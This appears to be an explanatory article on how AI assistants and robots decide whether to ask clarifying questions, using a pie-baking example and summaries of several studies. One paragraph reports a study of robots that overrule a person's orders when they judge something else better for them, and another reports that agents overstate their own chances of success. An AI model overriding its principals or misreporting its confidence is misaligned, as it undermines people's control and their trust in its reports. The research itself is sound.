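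People like yes/no questions because they take little effort, but this also makes them easy to answer without thinking. A question like "Apple, blueberry or cherry?" would be safer, because "yes" isn't an answer to it.

If frequent questions do encourage this habit, a trivial question can make a later, more important one less useful. Asking about the crust pattern is worth only about 0.09 points. If it makes Alice 5 percentage points more likely to say yes to the next question without reading it, the question about the filling loses 0.15 points of value, so the robot shouldn't ask about the pattern even if Alice wouldn't mind.

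## How can an assistant compute whether to ask?

For the pie, we could list the sensible plans and compare their scores by hand. An assistant that does many kinds of work must consider far more actions and far more things the person might want, so it needs a procedure that compares plans automatically.

The exact procedure works backwards from the end of the task. Let V(s, b) be the best score the assistant can expect from state s with belief b. Then

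V(s, b) = max_a [ R(s, b, a) + Σ_o P(o | s, b, a) · V(s′, b_o) ]

Here a is any possible action, including a question. R is the expected reward from the action itself, which is negative for a question. The assistant then sees or hears something, o, which leaves it with a new state, s′, and a new belief, b_o.

Take the evening when Alice gets home at five, and the robot loses 2 points for calling her at the office or 0.5 for asking her in the kitchen. If the crust is ready at five, asking her then leads to a score of 9.5 and filling the crust with apples without asking leads to 7, so the robot's position at five is worth 9.5. At four, calling her leads to 8 and making the crust leads to 9.5, so the robot makes the crust. It needs no special rule for when to defer, because the formula already accounts for the chance to ask later.

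### Why the exact answer is out of reach

The number of positions to consider quickly becomes a problem. If an assistant can take any of six actions at each step and might see or hear any of three things after each action, there are 18 branches after one step and about 3.6 trillion after ten.

A shortcut is unlikely to fix this in general. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is *PSPACE-complete*, even in their model, where only the person's goal is hidden, and even if every action has a predictable effect. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody has found a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists think none exists.

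The proof turns a known hard problem into a task for an assistant. A person and an assistant take turns setting switches, and the person sets theirs by tossing a coin. The hidden goal is one condition from a long list, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". To be sure of meeting it, the assistant needs a strategy that satisfies every condition on the list, however the coin lands. The hard problem is working out whether such a strategy exists.

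This person is unusual because their actions give no hint of their goal until it is too late. Someone who wants a cherry pie, by contrast, will usually reach for the cherries. Fern and colleagues therefore looked for easier cases in which people behave more sensibly.

### When a short-sighted rule is good enough

In one such case, the assistant offers a piece of help, such as opening a door or suggesting a shortcut to a folder, before each of the person's actions. The person accepts any offer that suits their goal, and an unwanted offer does no harm. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the surroundings can change at random, but a simple rule performs nearly as well as the best policy. The assistant considers all the goals that the person's behaviour hasn't ruled out, and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighted by how likely each goal was at the start.

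Every rejected offer at least halves the total probability of the remaining goals. If the offer suited goals with at least half of that probability, the rejection rules them out. If it suited goals with less than half, then so did the action the person took instead, because otherwise the assistant would have offered that action, and only the goals that action suits remain. So if someone is looking for one of 1,024 equally likely folders, the assistant will make at most ten wrong suggestions, however long the search takes. When some goals are likelier than others, the expected number of wrong suggestions is at most the entropy of the starting probabilities, in bits.

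No rule can do much better in every task, because in some tasks any assistant's expected number of rejections is at least half the logarithm of the number of goals. If each goal has only one acceptable action at each point, the short-sighted rule is exactly optimal.

The guarantee holds only if wrong help is harmless. It would cover a robot that holds out a bag of apples for Alice to take or ignore, but not one that tips the apples into the crust. It also doesn't cover questions, which Fern and colleagues left out of their experiments. They expected that an assistant could handle questions by looking only a few steps ahead.

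### Trying out a question before asking it

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use language models to look one step ahead. Their method, REVOIR (short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), goes through these steps at each turn:

1. A language model writes several guesses at what the user wants. It scores how well each guess fits the conversation, and the scores become weights that add up to one.
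2. The model drafts what it would do now and rates the result under each guess. The weighted average is the value of acting.
3. The model proposes some questions. For each question, it plays a user with each of the guessed wishes in turn and writes that user's reply.
4. After each imagined reply, it updates the weights, drafts a new action and rates it again. The weighted average, minus the burden of the question and reply, is the value of asking.
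5. If the best question is worth more than acting, the assistant asks it. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose the model gives apple, blueberry and cherry scores of 10, 6 and 4, which become weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Baking apple is then worth 7 points. Suppose also that asking a question loses 1 point. The three imagined users each answer "Which fruit?" differently, and each answer leads to a pie worth 10, so asking this question is worth 9. All three answer "yes" to "Would you like it warm?", so the weights don't change, the robot would still bake apple, and asking is worth 6. The robot asks about the fruit because that option is worth the most.

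The weights are only rough stand-ins for probabilities, since a guess with a score of 10 isn't necessarily twice as likely as one with a score of 5. Language models can also give the probability of a piece of text directly, but that probability changes with typos and length, which have nothing to do with what the user wants.

This imagining takes computation. In a test on ambiguous questions with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), while an agent that only reasoned in a sentence before each step used 2,600.

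### Answering ambiguous questions

In that test, a user might ask who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* without saying which version of the film they meant. A second language model played the user and rated the final answer from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and 0.619 when it was shown the correct answer and only had to reword it. REVOIR scored 0.537 with about two questions per conversation and 0.553 with between five and six, closing between a third and a half of that gap.

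The simpler agent scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, so with this model REVOIR mainly reduced the number of questions. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B and with GPT-5.4-mini, it also gave better answers than the simpler agent. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned for longer instead of using REVOIR, it asked very few questions and its answers didn't consistently improve.

When allowed more than minimal reasoning, another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, beat all the methods that asked questions. It did so without asking any, by giving long answers that covered several meanings. For the question about Santa, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. This is a reward-robust action, since the user gets the right name whichever version they meant. The rating didn't penalise length, though, and a user who wanted one name might have preferred a short question to a long list.

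Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measured the burden on the user in words. In one setting, the user was willing to read 100 words and write 50 in each message. Messages within these limits carried no penalty. Beyond them, the penalty rose steadily to 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the limit. A ten-word question therefore carried no penalty, even if it would have interrupted a real person.

### Cooking for someone with unknown preferences

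The second test took place in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant had to prepare a meal, such as an omelette for breakfast, for a user with hidden preferences, like non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Some assistants had already seen the preferences of some of these users, so the table separates results for familiar and new users.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions per task |
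|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | About 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | About 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | About 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users' preferences | 58.8% | 56.0% | About 2 |
| Knows every preference from the start | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR beat the fine-tuned assistant by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions. The figure for new users is fairer, because for familiar users the examples in REVOIR's prompt included the user's own preferences.

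The improvement depended on how REVOIR represented the user's preferences as well as on its rule for when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a version with the same rule in which each guess was a complete list of the user's preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33 to 36% of them, about the same as simpler agents. The version in the table gave each preference its own probability, so it could be fairly sure about the milk and still unsure about the drinks. These separate probabilities made the rule much more useful.

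Each question in this test carried a penalty of 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. REVOIR should therefore have asked any question that it predicted would raise the share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points. It stopped after about two questions, so it must have predicted almost no benefit from a third. But the assistant that was given every preference did 9.5 points better for new users, which suggests there was more to learn. REVOIR may have missed questions that would have been useful only in combination, because it looks just one question ahead.

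REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it touched any food, whereas the competing assistants could ask while they cooked. It estimates the value of acting by simulating a whole plan to the end, without stopping partway to ask a question. It therefore can't find the plan in which the robot makes the crust and asks Alice at five. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that asking questions partway through a task will require new ways to estimate a question's value.

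### Acting first and letting the person correct it

REVOIR can, however, account for what it might learn *after* acting. If the user can reject an answer and explain what was wrong with it, a first attempt does some of the work of a question. The value of acting becomes

value of first attempt + chance of a correction × (value of second attempt − burden of correction)

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the assistant's best guess is right half the time, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. If the first answer is final, guessing is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong guess, guessing is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the assistant should guess. Guessing is better here because the user has to reply only if the guess is wrong, as when the robot texted Alice its guess.

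The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B when the users were willing to read and write the most words. The first two methods are versions of REVOIR, and the third is the simpler agent.

| How the assistant decided | Questions when its answer was final | Questions when the user could correct it | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Information gain | 9.1 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
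| Reasoning in a sentence | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

With corrections allowed, all three methods gave answers of similar quality, but the value-of-information version needed the fewest questions and corrections in total. The simpler agent was told it could answer sooner and rely on corrections, yet it asked more questions than before. How much REVOIR benefited from corrections depended on the word limits. With the tightest limits, its total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

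For physical work, a correction also has to cover the effort of undoing the mistake. If p is the probability that the assistant's guess is wrong, k is what a correction loses and c is what a question loses, acting first is better when

p × k < c

Suppose Alice is in the kitchen, where asking her loses 0.5 points. The robot could start putting apples in the crust while she watches. If she objects, it has to scoop them out, and the delay and bother lose 1.2 points. When the robot is 50% sure that she wants apple, starting loses 0.6 on average, so it should ask. When it is 70% sure, starting loses only 0.36, so it should start. Once the pie is baked, it is too late to change the filling, and a mistake loses the full 6 points. If the robot can't start until Alice has left the room, it should ask first unless it is more than about 92% sure.

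Starting without asking also relies on the person noticing a mistake. If there is a 20% chance that Alice misses the mistake and ends up with the wrong pie, then a robot that is 70% sure loses 0.3 × (0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 6) = 0.65 points on average by starting, so it should ask after all.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found some evidence that people are less strict than simulated users. They asked nine people to read logged conversations, imagine that they were the user and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations, but they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Six of those ten looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. An assistant that relies on people to correct it may therefore leave more errors in place than the simulations suggest.

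Language models played all the users in the two main tests. The results on ambiguous questions held up when the simulated user sometimes gave an unhelpful reply, such as "Just go with your best guess." But the tests don't show how real people would react to the questions.

### Choosing from a fixed list

The agents in Dong and colleagues' experiments use the same one-step comparison, but in a more restricted setting. Whereas REVOIR generates its own guesses and possible replies in free text, these agents start from a fixed list of possibilities and ask a language model for the probability of each. They ask only yes/no or multiple-choice questions, so they can go through every possible reply, have the model re-estimate the probabilities after each one, and average the results. Once an agent commits to a final choice, the user can't correct it.

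Besides the games of guessing an animal or a diagnosis, Dong and colleagues tried two tasks closer to office work. In one, the agent saw five of a user's past choices of flight and had to pick the best of three new flights, which differed in eight ways, such as price and number of stops. In the other, it shopped online from requests that the researchers had made vague, such as "buy a t-shirt" with no size, colour or brand. These are the scores with GPT-4.1 when each question lost 0.05 points:

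| Task | Never asking | Best simple rule | Value of information | Questions with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten animals and one diagnosis | 0.70 | 8.30 (ask ten questions) | 9.07 | 11.5 per animal, 8.0 per diagnosis |
| Choosing a flight | 0.17 | 0.22 (ask two questions) | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Shopping | 0.54 | 0.54 (never ask) | 0.52 | 1.7 |

The value-of-information agent did clearly better in the guessing games and slightly better with flights. In the shopping task, the answers didn't improve the purchases enough to justify the questions. Dong and colleagues count their method as equal or better in 18 of 20 comparisons, but some of these were narrow losses. For example, when each question reduced the score by only 0.01 points, their method scored 14.14 in the guessing games, while a rule of asking up to 20 questions scored 14.40. The method's main advantage is that nobody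 had to tune it for each task, whereas the simple rules in the table are the best of several that the researchers tried.

The flight task also shows an agent asking too little. Each question lost the agent 0.05 points, but when the researchers set it to act as if the loss were only 0.01, it asked 1.5 questions on average instead of 0.8. Its score rose from 0.25 to 0.28, even with the full 0.05 deducted for each question. The agent had underestimated the value of the answers, the opposite of the mistake Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have made in the guessing games when the penalty for asking was high. Both tasks used the same rule for deciding when to ask, so the results depend heavily on how well the model estimates the probabilities that go into the rule.

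Every question in these experiments carried the same penalty, whether it was the first or the tenth. Dong and colleagues chose this for simplicity and say their rule would work with a more realistic measure of effort. Like REVOIR, the rule wasn't tested with real users.

### Planning around what the person will do next

An assistant can look much further ahead if it learns by watching the person and doesn't have to consider every question it might ask. *AssistanceZero* describes an assistant that helps a person build a house in the computer game Minecraft. Only the person can see a plan of the house. They work at the same time and never talk.

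Some jobs here, such as digging the foundation, are like making the crust, because the assistant can do them while knowing very little about the house. It needs to know much more before it adds the final decorations. Each correct block that the person or the assistant places or removes earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Even after a lot of adjustment, it built only about 7% of the house.

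Their own method separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. A chess program is given the rules and what counts as winning, but the assistant doesn't know what the finished house looks like or what the person will do next. A neural network therefore predicts both, giving probabilities for the type of block at each position in the grid and for the person's next action.

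To decide whether to take an action, the assistant imagines taking it, samples a likely next action by the person, and calculates the expected reward given its current guess about the house. As it continues the search from there, it adds the person's imagined actions to the history and updates its guess about the house. This lets the assistant plan around what it will learn later, which REVOIR can't do while it works.

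With a simulated person, this assistant built about 26% of the house, and the number of actions the person took fell from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3%. In a separate test, the assistant did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose each action directly. An assistant like this can therefore do most of its planning before it starts working with the person, whereas REVOIR has to simulate new conversations every time.

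The assistants' performance depended heavily on the simulated person they trained with. They did worst when that person chose nearly perfect actions. The best training partners combined planning with imitation of real players, based on 18 recorded games by five people.

In a small test of this method, sixteen people each built the same house several times, with different kinds of help. They needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than alone. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert.

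People were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. Once, after it had built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks and it removed the others. However, the reward has no separate penalty for the person's effort. A wrong block loses 1 point and removing it earns the point back, whoever removes it, so the only lasting loss is time. A person who had to keep correcting the assistant's mistakes would probably count that effort as a loss too.

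*AssistanceZero* also outlines how the method could apply to chat assistants. Messages would become actions, a language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the user got what they wanted. Asking a question would be one more action the search could choose, before, during or after the work. The researchers haven't yet built this version. It would have to search through possible sentences instead of blocks, and its simulated users would have to answer questions the way people do.

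## What if the assistant is wrong about what it does not know?

The robot uses its own probabilities to decide whether to ask, so if they are wrong, it can do the arithmetic correctly and still make the wrong choice. Suppose it is 95% sure that Alice wants apple, but on evenings like this one she wants apple only half the time. A wrong pie loses 6 points, so the robot values the question about the filling at 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points, when it is really worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. If asking loses between 0.3 and 3 points, the robot will stay silent when it should ask.

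The error also affects plans to ask later. On the evening when Alice gets home at five, making the crust and then asking her scores 9.5. The overconfident robot expects to score 9.7 by filling the crust with apples without asking, so it does that and scores 7 on average.

Being too unsure usually does less harm than being too sure. If asking loses 1 point, a robot that is 50% sure when it should be 95% sure wastes 0.7 points by asking, while the overconfident robot loses 2 by not asking. The unsure robot will also hear "apple" evening after evening and can correct its probabilities, but the overconfident one may never find out it was wrong unless Alice complains.

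### Probabilities that are too high

AI agents often overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate their probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agents had less information. The differences weren't always significant.

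*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that agents' confidence was consistently higher than their success rate with all three methods it tested. It attributes this to agents' tendency to justify an action once they have committed to it. Both papers measured confidence in success, which depends on skill as well as on understanding the request, so the figures don't show how overconfident agents are about what people want.

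Inflated scores are still useful if they are higher on the jobs where the robot is more often right. If the robot was right on half of the past jobs where it reported 95%, a designer can replace that score with 50%. This is called *recalibration*, and it brings the value of the question back to 3 points. But it requires past jobs for which someone recorded the right answer, and a robot that rarely asks will collect few of them.

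### A pie that isn't on the list

Recalibration doesn't help if Alice wants rhubarb and the robot is considering only apple, blueberry and cherry. Bayes' rule updates each probability by multiplying it, so rhubarb's probability starts at zero and stays there.

Evidence for rhubarb can even make the robot surer of something else. Suppose Alice says she would like "something sharp". The robot assumes she would say this with probability 0.3 if she wanted cherry, 0.02 if she wanted apple and 0.01 if she wanted blueberry. Its probability for cherry rises from 0.2 to 0.82, and the value it puts on asking falls from 3 points to 1.1. If a call loses 2 points, the remark stops the robot from calling.

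*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot only considers which candidate is right, not whether any of them is. It proposes that the robot also check how well its candidates explain the person's actions, and use the result to decide how to learn from those actions. In the example, the robot had given a remark like Alice's only a 7% chance. One unlikely remark proves little, but if she keeps surprising the robot, its list of candidates is probably missing something.

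A simpler precaution is to reserve some probability for "something else". If the robot that is 95% sure of apple sets aside 10% for fillings it hasn't thought of, its probability for apple falls to 85.5%. Asking is then worth 0.87 points instead of 0.3, provided the robot can make whatever Alice names. It should also ask "Which fruit would you like?" rather than "Apple, blueberry or cherry?", because she might answer the second question with whichever filling is closest to rhubarb.

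*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) gives a reason to prefer a list that is too long to one that is too short. It studies robots that can overrule a person's order when they calculate that something else would be better for them. Robots whose model left out something the person cared about obeyed less often than they should have, while those whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more often and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. But a longer list leaves fewer steps that suit every candidate.

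### Misreading an answer

Even with the right list and sensible probabilities, the robot can misunderstand what Alice tells it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

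The usual user model makes this mistake easy, because the probability of a choice depends on the alternatives:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r_θ(c)) / Σ_{c′ in C} exp(β · r_θ(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, θ is a candidate reward, r_θ(c) is the score θ gives c, and β is how reliably people pick the best option. C is the *choice set*, the options the person was choosing from, which the robot usually has to guess.

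Suppose the robot texts "Apple, blueberry or cherry?" but Alice's phone cuts the message off after "blueberry". She replies "blueberry", and the robot becomes certain that she wants blueberry. But if she had wanted cherry, she would have had to choose between the other two, and half the time she would have picked blueberry. The robot should be only 75% sure, and checking with her would be worth 1.5 points, but the robot gives checking a value of 0.

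Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across a grid containing lava to a robot that was mistaken in various ways about which routes they could have chosen. In most cases the mistake didn't change the robot's plan. When the best route was open to the person and the robot had overlooked some of their other options, it tended to be overconfident. When it assumed the person had options they didn't have, it tended to be underconfident. That is the opposite of what happened with Alice's text, so the direction of the error depends on the case.

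A few mistakes were much worse. One simulated person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed they could have taken several shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that they liked long routes and lava. This could happen only when the person had options the robot didn't account for, the robot assumed options the person didn't have, and the best route wasn't open to the person. The average loss in such cases was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for every other kind of mistake. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely.

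### Why silence isn't approval

People also reveal something by what they don't do. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of someone who switches a robot off, thereby choosing not to correct it or talk to it. By the same reasoning, if Alice sees the robot reach for the apples and doesn't object, it is more likely that she wants apple. How much more likely depends on whether she would have noticed a mistake and bothered to mention it.

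| Chance that Alice would object to the wrong filling | Probability of apple after she says nothing | Value of asking her |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 91% | 0.55 |
| 40% | 62.5% | 2.25 |
| 0% | 50% | 3 |

The robot was 50% sure that Alice wanted apples before it reached for them. If asking loses 1 point and the robot assumes that Alice would object 90% of the time, when the true figure is 40%, it will carry on without asking.

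Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help. If Alice is on the phone with her back turned, five minutes of silence are no more informative than one. A robot that treated each minute as a separate 40% chance for her to object would be 93% sure she wanted apple after five minutes.

The robot might learn more from Alice's face. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), people smiled and nodded when a robot did the right thing, and frowned or looked away when it did the wrong thing. But some people were more expressive than others, and some reactions didn't fit what the robot had done. The robot would need to know how Alice usually looks when she is displeased before it could learn much from a blank expression.

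### Asking when more than one option survives

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses a program's past mistakes to decide how many options it should keep open. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in a system called KnowNo, which works like this:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
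2. The model gives a probability to each option.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose among those that remain.

The designer sets the threshold using N earlier situations in which someone has marked the right option. Each situation gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. The designer picks an acceptable failure rate ε, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and finds the score q in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number. The threshold is 1 − q.

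Suppose the robot has records of 19 evenings, and Alice accepts a failure rate of 10%. The threshold is the 18th-highest (20 × 0.9 = 18) of the 19 probabilities the robot gave to the right filling, which is the second-lowest. Tonight it gives apple 0.95, blueberry 0.03 and cherry 0.02. If it gave similar probabilities on those evenings and its favourite was wrong only once, the threshold is 0.95. Only apple reaches it, so the robot bakes apple. If its favourite was wrong on half the evenings, the right filling often had a probability of just 0.02. The threshold is then 0.02, and all three fillings reach it, so the robot asks.

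The method guarantees that

P(the right option survives) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If they are poor, more options remain and the robot asks more often. For jobs with several steps, Ren and colleagues kept the guarantee by using the lowest probability the model gave to a right option at any step.

But the guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If Alice's tastes change in summer, a guarantee based on winter records no longer holds. To extend the guarantee to finished tasks, Ren and colleagues also assumed that the person always chooses correctly, the model has an accurate description of the objects, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. KnowNo therefore corrects for inaccurate probabilities but not for a wrong model of the user.

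In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, which the language model only partly knew. The target was a 75% success rate. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that keeps adding options until their total probability reaches a set level. They tuned this rule so that its plans were right as often as KnowNo's.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps at which it asked | Tasks in which it asked at least once |
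|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler rule | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Across all experiments, KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than the alternatives. In a kitchen test, it asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list. The robot's plans met the 85% target with both models.

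KnowNo would probably make the crust before asking about the filling, since it evaluates only the next step. But like any method with a fixed confidence threshold, it doesn't account for the stakes or for how much the question would burden the person. If 30% of a robot's pies were for parties, it could get half of those wrong and still meet an 85% target by getting every ordinary pie right.

### Conformal methods in 2025 and 2026

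Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions and drop some of KnowNo's assumptions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model itself to leave fewer options open, so the robot asks for help less often. *AmbiK* (2025) provides ambiguous kitchen tasks for testing such methods.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. The system predicts the results of ten possible movements, describes them in words, and has a model pick those that fit the instruction. If one result passes the threshold, the robot acts. If several pass, it asks the person which one they meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take over the controls and show it what to do, then learns from the demonstration.

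The model was very overconfident at first. When told to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, it favoured the right-hand hole if all ten imagined movements went there, even though the user might be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues had it list what the user might mean before it judged the movements. Combined with conformal prediction, this met the 85% target with fewer unnecessary questions. When the model reasoned step by step instead, it often asked a question nearly every time.

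In a test with a cup and two bins, an uncalibrated version of the system raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when the instructions were clear, but by only 15 when they were ambiguous. Letting the robot ask questions added another 15 points in the ambiguous cases. The test included just 20 trials of each kind.

Chatbots are harder to calibrate because they can write almost anything, rather than choosing from a short list of options. *Conf-Gen* (2026) instead calibrates when a chatbot should stop asking. A language model rates how ambiguous the user's request still is, and the method guarantees that in at least a chosen share of conversations, the request will be clear before the chatbot answers. Raising that share means asking more questions. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the clarification was worth the user's time.

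*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that conformal prediction still requires the calibration examples and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order makes no difference to their joint probability. A user who gradually changes will break this condition.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An assistant that chooses the wrong pie filling 10% of the time may be acceptable, but not one that puts almonds in a pie for a guest with a nut allergy that often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a *mentor* what to do before it acts. The agent never sees how risky its actions are, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. The aim is for the agent to be almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

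They first proved that this is impossible in general. If situations fall into many types, and knowing the right action in one type doesn't help with the others, an agent that rarely asks will have to guess in most of them. The small risks from these guesses add up until a disaster is almost certain.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and if advice carries over between similar situations. Formally, using the mentor's advice from situation s′ in situation s adds a risk of at most

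L × distance between s and s′

where L is a constant. The agent learns to predict the mentor's choices. It follows its prediction if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar situation, and otherwise it asks. A robot that had cooked only for Alice's family would therefore ask before giving almonds to a new guest.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also earn a high reward, in settings where one action can permanently close off later options. Over T steps, the number of questions grows no faster than about

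T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. The total reward lost compared with the mentor grows at the same rate. Both therefore shrink as a share of T, but very slowly when n is large. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives these shares of steps with a question:

| Steps | One feature | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 66% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 53% |

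A real kitchen has far more than ten features. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, because if the robot treats the new guest as another member of the family, it won't ask about the almonds.

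### Learning how far to trust an answer

Plaut and colleagues judge the agent by the mentor's answers, but an assistant may have to ask people who are often wrong. It can learn how reliable they are. Suppose Alice's brother either knows her tastes and names the right pie 90% of the time, or guesses and is right a third of the time. If the robot thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, his answer is worth 0.7 points. If he turns out to be right once, the robot becomes 73% sure that he knows her tastes, and his next answer is worth about 1.5 points. If he is wrong, the robot is only 13% sure, and there is no point in asking him again.

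Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, built this into an agent that also decides when to ask. The agent treats the adviser's reliability as a hidden part of the state, with five possible levels from random to nearly perfect. After each suggestion, it updates its beliefs about both the task and the adviser.

They tested it on a chase in which the agent had to find and catch a moving target. Each request took up a turn while the target kept moving. The table shows average scores, where closer to zero is better.

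| Agent | Score with random advice | Requests | Score with good advice | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −10.8 | 0 | −10.8 | 0 |
| Assumes the advice is good | −15.0 | 21.6 | −7.3 | 3.5 |
| Learns how good the advice is | −11.3 | 0.3 | −7.4 | 3.2 |

With good advice, the learning agent did nearly as well as an agent that assumed from the start that the advice was good, and it soon stopped asking the random adviser. It also coped with an adviser that didn't fit any of the five levels and suggested a direction only when the target was near certain walls. When an adviser could get better or worse over time, an agent that allowed for this adapted faster, but it asked the random adviser more often (5.8 times per chase). All the advisers were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with people, who may be reliable about some things and not others.

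In a second task, collecting rock samples, the agent lost 1 point each time it asked for advice. With a nearly perfect adviser, an agent that assumed the advice was good scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 for one that never asked. The learning agents never asked either, because they began with too little trust in the adviser for a first question to seem worthwhile, so they never found out how good the advice was.

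## Do today's AI agents ask at the right moment?

An AI agent that runs on a language model may take a hundred steps on a single request, so a misunderstanding at the start can spoil a lot of work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures how quickly missing information loses its value. The researchers took 84 tasks whose instructions left something out, and supplied it when the agent was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through. The agent couldn't ask for it and just received a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

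The percentages refer to the average number of steps the same model took with full instructions. If it averaged 20 steps, the 30% message arrived at the sixth. For comparison, the agents also did each task with full instructions from the start, and without ever receiving the information.

The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short jobs using online tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real programs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did tasks from all three, while DeepSeek V3.2 did only those from MCP-Atlas. Each model had three attempts at everything it was given, making more than 6,000 runs in total.

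The missing piece could be the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (such as a date range) or background knowledge. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and missing piece | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
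| Online tools, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Coding, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Coding, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Coding, constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

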